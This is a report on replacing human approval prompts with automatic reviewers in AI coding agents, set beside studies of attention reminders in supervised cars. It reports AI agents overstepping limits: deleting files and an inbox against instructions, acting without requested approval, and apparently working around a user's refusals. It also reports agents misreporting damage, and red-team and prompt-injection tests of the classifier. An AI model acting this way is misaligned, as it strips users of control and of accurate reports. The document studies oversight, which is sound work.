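Anthropic published the classifier's error rates at launch. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overreach could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% by chance alone.

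In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) without mentioning overwriting the shared history. Users who give vague instructions therefore have more to check afterwards.

Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully.

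### The decision to make it the default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers could still choose. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except for organizations with its settings for US health-privacy law, which still start in manual mode.

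The main evidence came from the experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell over a session, but the classifier's stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, and the other 110 got past both. Having an equally hurried person review the commands it allowed would therefore have added little.

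Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode. If others behave like the engineer at Gusto, who goes back to manual checks for production systems, manual sessions will contain more work that can go badly wrong.

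Outside firms ran two more tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier and reported weaknesses. After Anthropic made fixes, the classifier missed 7% of those attacks, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs hid hostile instructions in material that agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time even with the checks switched off, so most of that resistance came from the models themselves.

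### What users were told

In its March launch post, Anthropic said that auto mode reduced risk compared with skipping all permissions but "doesn't eliminate it entirely". It warned that the classifier might allow some risky actions, for instance when the user's intent was ambiguous, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

Anthropic doesn't repeat the advice about isolated environments in its August announcement. It says some risk remains because auto mode depends on a classifier. For high-stakes work on live systems, it says, "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself". Both statements come near the end of a post listed as a 16-minute read.

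Users who had never picked a default got the one-time notice inside the product. In the VS Code editor, it stays on the new-conversation screen until the user dismisses it. Users who had chosen another default might see a single question asking whether to switch. The notice links to documentation in which Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises people to use it where they trust the general direction of the task, and "not as a replacement for review on sensitive operations".

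So Anthropic did tell users that they were still responsible for part of the checking. But it didn't define a sensitive operation in the documentation's warning, or say in either the warning or the announcement whether users should read through the ordinary commands afterwards.

According to the documentation, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so users may lose some of those questions along with the approval prompts. The classifier enforces a user's instruction such as "don't push", but that instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to set a rule that forbids the action.

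### Codex and the consumer apps

Codex relies first on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's June 2026 description, it can normally read, edit and run commands in a version-controlled folder without asking, with network access off, and it asks before going further. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) still described file and network limits under the user's control. Approval requests go to the user by default. A setting called Auto-review lets the user send them to a reviewing model instead, but OpenAI says prompts about letting Codex operate other applications still go to the user.

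The nearest equivalents in the two coding agents are as follows.

| What the user wants | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Explore without changing files | Plan mode | Read-only sandbox |
| Approve most risky actions | Manual mode | "Untrusted" policy |
| Let it work in the project and ask about the rest | Accept-edits mode, though most commands still prompt | "On-request" policy (recommended for version-controlled folders) |
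| Have a second model approve | Auto mode (the default) | Auto-review (optional) |
| Never be asked, with limits still in force | "Don't ask" mode, which refuses anything that would have prompted | "Never" policy inside a sandbox |
| Remove nearly all limits | Bypass permissions | Full access |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 (about 93%) stayed in the sandbox, so they needed neither the user's approval nor a model's review. The other 720 would have prompted the user. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask in the other 3.

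Consumer products are doing the same. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It said that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". That description leaves out the risky actions that the check misses, and it reached people who may never have read a shell command.

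Permission settings in consumer products have not always worked as labeled. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude sometimes created one without asking. They reproduced this on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic in July. This is worse than an ordinary missing prompt because a user who has picked that setting has good reason to think Claude won't act without asking.

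The other agents tested had different faults. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, did not let users revoke its access to a folder in an old session. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and users could not relax this. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required. Codex labelled its automatic review clearly, but users could only turn it on or off for a whole session. Companies update these products quickly, so some of these details may have changed.

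Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or a reviewing model that users can barely see or control. None of the 21 research proposals they surveyed fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it.

### How many dangerous actions still run

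A catch rate means little until the deployer multiplies it by the number of dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 1% of them (100) are dangerous, and every dangerous action reaches the check. The 1% is invented and probably high, but it keeps the numbers round.

| Check | Published catch rate | Dangerous actions that run | Run without the user seeing a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
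| Prompts, handled as Anthropic's testers did | 13.6% | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code's classifier, on the same planted commands | 89% | 11 | 11 |
| Claude Code's classifier, on real overreach | 83% | 17 | 17 |
| Codex's reviewer, on artificial overreach | 90.3% | 10 | 10 |
| No check | 0% | 100 | 100 |

The test cases differ, so the table can't be used to rank the two companies' reviewers. It does show that far fewer dangerous actions run when a deployer replaces prompts with an automatic reviewer, but no person has seen the ones that do. A user who approved a bad command at a prompt might remember it when something breaks. If an automatic reviewer approved it, the user has to find it in a log and may not know there is anything to look for.

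If 10 of the 100 dangerous actions took place inside Codex's sandbox, they would skip review and all 10 would run, along with about 9 of the 90 that reached the reviewer. The sandbox would limit the damage those 10 could do, but nearly twice as many dangerous actions would run without the user being told.

At a more realistic share of dangerous actions, false alarms outnumber correct blocks. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, Claude Code's classifier would miss one or two and stop the rest. At its published false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would also block about 40 harmless actions, so fewer than one in five blocks would be justified. Users who notice this may get used to overriding blocks, and approval fatigue could return even with fewer prompts.

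The number of missed dangerous actions also grows with the amount of work. The testers missed 86 of the 100 dangerous actions and the classifier missed 17, so an agent under automatic review could do about five times as much work before as many dangerous actions got through as under hurried approval. For a user who would have missed only 5 of the 100, automatic review is worse from the start.

### Does removing prompts weaken supervision?

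Users may object that an agent that stops asking has less supervision, whatever the deployer calls the replacement. Anthropic replies that removing the prompts took away little supervision because people were hardly reading them. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence for this, since most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reader would have approved them too. The planted commands are much better evidence, because any careful reader should have stopped them and six out of seven testers did not.

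A developer whose own database is at risk might read commands more closely than testers who knew they were in a study. Anthropic didn't test people who were trying to review carefully, so its results don't show how a careful user would compare with the classifier. The experiment also measured only whether someone stopped a command, not what users learn from seeing commands.

The reply is strongest for people who had already stopped approving each command, because automatic review adds a check where they had little or none. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI let Codex run any command that began with "python".

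Until August, manual approval was the default, so a programmer who read every prompt had no reason to select it. The settings file did not distinguish that programmer from one who approved everything without reading, and Anthropic moved both to auto mode. The figures are a good reason to offer automatic review and to drop prompts about routine, reversible work, but a weaker reason to switch people who were reading carefully. Five months earlier, Anthropic itself had called auto mode arguably a regression for that group.

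Deployers can require approval for some actions without requiring it for all of them. In auto mode, a user can set a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands, and the classifier blocks production deployments by default. Messages to other people have less protection, which is why the manager at Garner Health had to change the settings to stop them. A deployer could require a prompt before these messages for everyone from the start. The prompt would appear rarely enough that people might still read it.

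## Anticipating how agent users behave once approvals are rare

A deployer that asks for approval only before a few serious actions expects users to read those prompts because they are rare. It also expects users to keep some watch over the actions that run without approval. Few studies have tested either expectation, and most of the evidence shows what users did but not why.

### What people do with the prompts that remain

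In August 2026, Ting Yan recruited 113 US residents who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel plans and errands (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 served the day's stated goals and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's private messages. Participants all saw the same descriptions of these actions and were told that the job was like supervising a new assistant.

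The groups differed in how they gave permission. One group approved or denied every action. A second had automatic review, in which a model had judged each action before the study. The model let eight actions run and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private information. Five actions fell outside those categories, so the agent took them without asking the user.

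| | Approve every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Share of all overreach that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

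Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. People who wrote their own rules let through the most overreach, about 1.4 more actions each than people who were asked to approve every action. That difference was still statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rules group and the automatic-review group was not.

Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which set no limit. Every action involving private information that day was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked the overreach without blocking anything legitimate. Ten people chose "never" for it and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they didn't know what was coming. Before the simulated day began, participants had also said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never" and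 later got a prompt for the matching overreach action. In 24 of those cases, they approved it.

Approving overreach is not always a mistake, because Yan defined overreach by what the task called for, and a user may welcome an action they didn't request. Of the people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. The approval rates therefore measure how often a prompt failed to stop an action outside the request, but not how often people failed to read the prompt.

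### Did people think something had screened the prompts?

One possible explanation for the higher approval rates is that users who get fewer prompts assume a filter has already removed the bad actions, and that whatever still reaches them is probably fine. They would then be extending an inference discussed earlier, that a missing prompt means someone else is checking, to the prompts that remain.

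The automatic-review group offers little support for this. Its approval rate was 5.8 percentage points higher than that of the group asked to approve everything. Yan reports no test of that gap, because the analysis compares only the rules group with each of the others. Even if every decision had been independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. Each person made seven decisions, so the decisions weren't independent, which makes the gap even weaker evidence.

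The screening explanation also fits badly with what these participants knew. Their instructions explained that the assistant would go ahead by itself when an action seemed to match the request, and would check with them when it was unsure. Seven of their ten prompts involved overreach, compared with seven of eighteen for the people who approved everything. Anyone who had understood the instructions should have treated a prompt as a reason for suspicion. There is no sign that they did, which should worry a deployer who hopes users will take rare prompts as warnings.

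The rules group's rate was much higher, but its participants had helped decide which prompts they would see. Someone who set "never" for private information got no prompt about private messages, so the count omits a refusal they would probably have made. The people who got that prompt may already have been more willing to approve it.

This can't account for most of the gap, though. If the 31 overreach actions that "never" rules blocked count as refusals, and the 15 that "allow" rules let through count as approvals, the rate falls only from 66.8% to 60.4%, still 20 percentage points above the rate for the group that approved everything.

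So something about the rules design let more overreach through, but the design differed from the others in several ways. People had spent time writing rules, received different instructions and answered fewer prompts, each triggered by one of their own rules. A person who has chosen "ask" may take the prompt as proof that the rule is working and see less need to refuse. Someone who has just read a general question about spending may find a $12 insurance policy modest by comparison. Yan collected ratings of effort, uncertainty, control, understanding and willingness to use the assistant, but didn't ask people why they approved an action or what they thought had already checked it.

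The study has smaller problems too. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar in the original random sample, where the rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved everything, but only 16 people in that sample wrote rules. The session took about eleven minutes and put no real money or messages at stake, so it can't show how people behave after months with an agent.

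### Wanting to be asked

Participants reported feeling a high degree of control under all three designs, and none of their ratings differed reliably between the rules group and the others. People who let through 60% of the overreach felt about as much in control as people who let through 40%.

*Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people feel more in control when an agent asks for approval selectively than when it asks every time. Its 450 participants used an agent that wrote messages for them in a group discussion, and they approved every message, none, or only those the agent flagged as possibly sensitive. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that security warnings often increased trust in an agent. A deployer that removes prompts and finds in a survey that its users feel in control has learned very little about whether they would stop a bad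 action.

People can be very dissatisfied when an agent acts without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview. When students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.65 for this task and 2.40 for one in which the agent identified the right version of an assignment to submit. A mistake with the assignment could have lowered the student's grade, but the student could still check the file before submitting it.

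One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused for a review. The student had expected a prompt that didn't exist, rather than taking its absence as permission to stop supervising. That expectation is dangerous in a different way, because a user may leave an agent alone believing it will stop before doing anything serious.

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that the agent acted without authorization even though it did the job well. The email task also got the lowest success rating of the five tasks, 3.70, so the evidence that the agent did it well is mixed. Because the tasks always came in the same order and the study used only one agent design, it can't isolate irreversibility as the cause. Still, these students clearly wanted a say before the email went out.

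The students' reaction, together with Yan's results, suggests that wanting to be asked is quite separate from being willing to refuse. Yan's rule-writers also wanted to be asked, but approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Users' demand for a prompt before an email is therefore not evidence that the prompt will stop much overreach, though it may still be worth keeping because it lets them correct a name or add a sentence.

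### From approving to interrupting

Approving actions is only one way to supervise an agent, and programmers seem to use it less as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

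Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of Claude Code turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users still supervise but do so by watching the agent and intervening. Beginners who approve each step can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely have to interrupt, whereas users who have switched approvals off can only step in while the agent is working.

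Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely anyone is watching. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people found a setting they would have preferred from the start. People who disliked the tool may also have left long before their 750th session.

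The interruption rate has a further weakness as a measure of supervision, because it counts turns and not actions. Suppose that a beginner's turn contains 5 actions and an experienced user's contains 20. Interrupting 5% of the short turns means one interruption per 100 actions, while interrupting 9% of the long ones means fewer than one per 200. The experienced user would be interrupting more turns and yet leaving more work untouched between interruptions. (The turn lengths are invented, since Anthropic doesn't break them down by experience.)

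Users don't always interrupt because they caught a mistake. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions instead fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise among public users as good signs, and both may be. But if either a rise or a fall can be good news, we can't learn much from the count alone about how well people are supervising.

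These figures also predate auto mode. The users measured had to choose to give up approvals, often after weeks of seeing what the agent did at each step, which may be how they learned when to interrupt. Programmers who started in September 2026 had auto mode from their first session, and nobody has yet shown that such users develop the same habit. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower outside software, where checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it.

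### What programmers can see, and why they stop looking

To supervise by interrupting, a user has to see what the agent is doing. Larissa Salerno and colleagues looked into this for *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewing 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveying 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The survey supports Anthropic's reading for many users but not for all. Asked how they oversee agents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop them, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. But 40.2% said they sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring. (People could pick several answers.)

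In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, although 62.6% doubted whether agents had really done what they claimed. The interviewees were less confident, and nearly half described their understanding as partial or absent. They could see outputs and changed files, but not how the agent chose its steps, how it used their data or what its sub-agents were doing. One interviewee had followed the work through individual permission messages, which were easy to understand, but after bypassing permissions was no longer sure what the agent was doing.

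Agents often display their reasoning as they work, and 67.0% of respondents said they check it or the logs. Yet 42.1% said they sometimes skip it or stop reading early because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. Showing everything doesn't replace an approval prompt very well if the user has to find the one line that matters.

About a third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend not to notice or admit this. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so alike that "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing and ship it if it passed a test. These sound like habituation and time pressure. Neither person said that checking was no longer their job, as someone who had inferred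 permission would. However, the survey took its answer options from the interviews, so it could easily have missed a reason that no interviewee raised.

Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval is weak evidence of what a user wants. A programmer who has approved the same command forty times may be happy for it to run unattended, or may have been approving it out of fatigue since the tenth time, and the record of clicks would be the same in both cases. A tool that learns permissions from past decisions could therefore create a standing rule that the user may not want.

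It can be just as hard to tell why an agent has stopped asking after a refusal. One interviewee had denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals, but thought Codex had worked around them. Someone who had looked away after the last refusal would have noticed only that the prompts had stopped.

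### When the damage gets through

Accident reports show what can happen when nobody checks an agent's actions, but not how often it happens. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The reports cover 13 products and date from February 2024 to March 2026. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the approval prompt had not told the user enough to make a sensible decision in 31 (some involved both). For example, a prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

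Sometimes the user relaxed a protection for one job and it stayed relaxed afterward. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 80 reports don't show that automatic approval makes accidents more likely. They are 28% of the total, and in Anthropic's data, users had full automatic approval on in between 20% and just over 40% of Claude Code sessions, depending on their experience. The products and periods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a share of 28% would be unremarkable even if automatic approval made no difference. People also don't file reports when nothing goes wrong, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate an accident rate.

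The reports are more useful on what a supervisor faces afterwards. Where the outcome is known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly unrecoverable, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction is known, and gave a false account of events in 11%. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, but that figure must be too high for accidents in general, because people can't report damage they never found. Checking at the end of a task works for a broken build but is a poor defence against a leaked password, because the leak can't be undone.

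A much-discussed accident in February 2026 involved a user who still required her agent to get approval. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had tested an OpenClaw agent on a low-stakes inbox, where it worked well for weeks, before connecting it to her real one. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

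Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction, the condensing of long conversations, which can also erase a user's instructions in Claude Code. The larger inbox filled the agent's working memory, and the instruction to wait was lost. A user would be unlikely to guess that this was why the agent stopped asking. The agent had not become more reliable, no second model had taken over, and nobody had decided that the prompts were a nuisance.

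The case rests mainly on Yue's own posts, and one accident can't show how common such failures are, but it does show two limits of supervising by exception. First, weeks of good behaviour in the test inbox were real evidence of how the agent handled small inboxes, but weak evidence of how it would handle a large one. Second, a user who is ready to intervene still needs a stop button within reach. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", though her job is making AI systems do what people intend. A less expert user would probably have been no more aware that the instruction could disappear.

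### Telling the explanations apart

Each of these behaviours has several plausible causes, which call for different remedies. A deployer could tell the causes apart with observations that are missing from the existing studies.

| Observed behaviour | Rival explanations | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| People with fewer prompts approved more of the overreach they saw (Yan) | They thought a filter had screened the prompts; they welcomed the extra action; the strictest people's rules removed their refusals from the count | Show everyone the same prompts, vary only a line saying whether anything has checked the action, and ask people what they believed and whether they wanted it |
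| Experienced users approve automatically more often and interrupt more turns (Anthropic) | They have switched to active monitoring; their tasks are harder; their turns are longer | Plant the same error in tasks of equal length and difficulty, and compare how many users catch it and how fast |
| A third of practitioners say they have become less careful (Salerno and colleagues) | Approval fatigue; complacency; inferred permission | Ask whether checking is still their job, then cut the number of prompts and see whether care returns, as it should if fatigue was the cause |
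| Students objected when an agent sent an email without asking (Pochampally and colleagues) | They want the last word on anything irreversible; they disliked this email; this agent's design surprised them | Vary reversibility, quality and advance notice separately, with the tasks in random order |
| Damage followed after users turned approvals off (Zhong and colleagues) | Approvals would have stopped it; users would have approved the command anyway; these users attempt riskier work | Assign approvals at random on comparable work, and count damage per hour |
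| A user was not in a position to stop an agent that she had told to wait (Goldman) | She relied on the instruction; she carried over trust from the test inbox; she was watching but had no quick way to stop it | Check the logs for when she was watching and when she first tried to stop it, and ask what she expected the agent to do |

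## Relaxing attention reminders in supervised driving

A Level 2 car steers and brakes continuously, so a request for permission would usually arrive too late to be useful. Instead, the car checks that the driver is paying attention. When a carmaker relaxes the attention reminders, the car checks less closely, but the driver's duty to supervise stays the same.

### How a car checks its driver

Cars can only infer a driver's attention from behaviour, as Mueller, Gershon and colleagues explain in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024). Some cars check for hands on the wheel, using a touch sensor or measuring torque, the small turning force that a hand applies. Others use a cabin camera to track the driver's eyes or head. A torque sensor doesn't register a hand resting still on the wheel, and it can't detect where the driver is looking.

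When the sensors stop detecting an attentive driver, the reminders escalate. Mueller and colleagues studied 2020 Tesla Model 3s, which then checked only for torque on the steering wheel. The car first showed a small grey icon, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip. Carmakers start gently because a sudden alarm is annoying and may startle a driver into swerving.

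The first, silent stage could last about 15 seconds, though, and a car at 70 mph travels about 470 metres in that time. A driver looking down at a phone might not see a silent icon on the central screen.

A deployer can relax the interval, strictness or consequence of attention reminders. The interval is how long a driver can go without showing attention before the next reminder. Strictness determines what the car accepts as attention, for instance whether a two-second glance at the touchscreen counts as a lapse. The consequence is what happens when the driver ignores a reminder, from a louder tone to a week without the feature.

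A carmaker can also cut reminders without lowering its standard for attention, by switching to a better sensor. If a camera shows that the driver is watching the road, checking for hands on the wheel is less necessary. Tesla has made roughly this change. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reports that earlier versions of its software required periodic steering input, and that Tesla now relies on an interior camera to judge whether the driver is monitoring the road. To the driver, a better sensor and a laxer standard can look the same, because both result in fewer reminders.

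### What NHTSA found in Autopilot crashes

Autopilot is Tesla's basic driver assistance, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarizes the agency's investigation of it, EA22002, which closed in April 2024 after nearly two years. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 145 of the remaining 467, the car lost grip on a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. Thirteen of these 211 crashes were fatal.

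NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could determine this. It was visible for five seconds or more in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19. At 70 mph, a car travels about 155 metres in five seconds. In the 135 incidents where investigators recovered the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time.

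These figures can't show how common inattention is among people who use Autopilot, because they leave out inattentive drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash. Late braking would also be expected in any collection of crashes, since drivers who brake early often avoid one. The figures don't give a crash rate either. Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The long visibility times are much stronger evidence of inattention in these crashes, because someone watching the road does not usually need five seconds to notice a lorry across it.

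The most important finding for anyone designing reminders is that these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", in NHTSA's words. The car had detected enough force on the wheel, often enough, to count them as engaged. But a driver could apply that force and then look at a phone, or keep a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else. Drivers could therefore satisfy the reminders without supervising, and a screen without reminders meant little more than that the driver had recently applied force to the wheel.

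### A weak check on a permissive system

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined weak driver monitoring with loose limits on when and how Autopilot operated. Drivers could easily switch Autopilot on, even on roads where Tesla didn't recommend using it. When a driver tried to adjust the car's path, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its automatic steering. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot drivers had to switch the feature back on after steering, which gave them a reason not to steer.

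A weak attention check and a capable system are worse together than either is alone. A system that often needs help keeps its driver busy, but a driver using a capable one may go an hour without having to do anything, so the check needs to be stricter. NHTSA concluded that the mismatch between Autopilot's weak check and its capabilities opened "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and that this gap led to foreseeable misuse. It added that the name "Autopilot" may also lead drivers to trust the system too much.

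That conclusion comes close to describing inferred permission, but NHTSA reached it without asking the drivers what they believed. It relied on crash data, its own tests of the cars, a comparison with other makers, its human-factors specialists and published research. There is strong evidence that drivers were not supervising, but only indirect evidence of what they expected of Autopilot, and some may have fully understood its limits.

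### The recall, and whether it worked

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts.

| Problem | Change | What it tightened |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers switch off the steering without noticing | An optional setting that makes steering overrides switch off the cruise control too | Clarity about who is driving |
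| Autopilot works away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls on other roads | Strictness |
| Drivers stop watching as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it is switched on | Strictness |
| Drivers stop watching later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced switch-offs | Consequence |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y) | Visibility of the reminder |

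None of these changes, as NHTSA lists them, shortens the wait for a reminder in the middle of an ordinary highway trip.

On the day NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes, nine of them frontal, in cars that already had the update, as well as the results of the agency's early tests. In tests without a usable camera view, engineers could find no difference between updated and older software in when the warnings began. The optional setting was off by default in recalled cars, and a driver could reverse it, even while driving. Tesla had also already changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that was supposed to follow switching on.

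Nobody outside Tesla knew how far the two million cars had driven with Autopilot on, so twenty crashes among them do not show that the remedy failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage, with and without the remedy, and for the number of hands-on-wheel warnings, so that it could calculate warnings per mile. A jump in that rate after the update would suggest that the check had become stricter. A later fall could mean either that drivers were watching more or that they had learned the new timing.

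By January 2026, the update had been installed in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether drivers watch the road. The query still appears to be open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

To study reminders on ordinary trips rather than in crashes, Mueller and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT, lent instrumented Model 3s for a month to 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system. Each got half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, and the cars issued 3,858 reminders, all but 72 of which ended at the first, silent stage.

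Over the month, the estimated rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per thousand miles, while the rate of escalated reminders fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers also responded slightly faster after the first week. A carmaker that tracked only escalated reminders would have concluded that its drivers were becoming much more attentive.

The video suggests otherwise. From ten seconds before a first-stage reminder to ten seconds after it, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. Time spent looking away from the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, and so did time spent on activities unrelated to driving. Once a reminder had stopped, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than they had at first. They seem to have learned how long they could do something else before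 getting a reminder, and what they had to do to make it stop.

The system also reminded drivers who were already obeying the hands-on rule. In about half of the first-stage cases that the researchers could code, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but had not moved it enough for the sensor. Drivers who get such reminders often enough learn that the message is about moving the wheel. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that people trained to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do just that.

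Lockouts seem to have worked better, though the evidence is thin. There were 16, nine in the first week and one in the last, but 12 involved a single driver, so the decline largely reflects one person learning. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, which may mean they had not understood the message.

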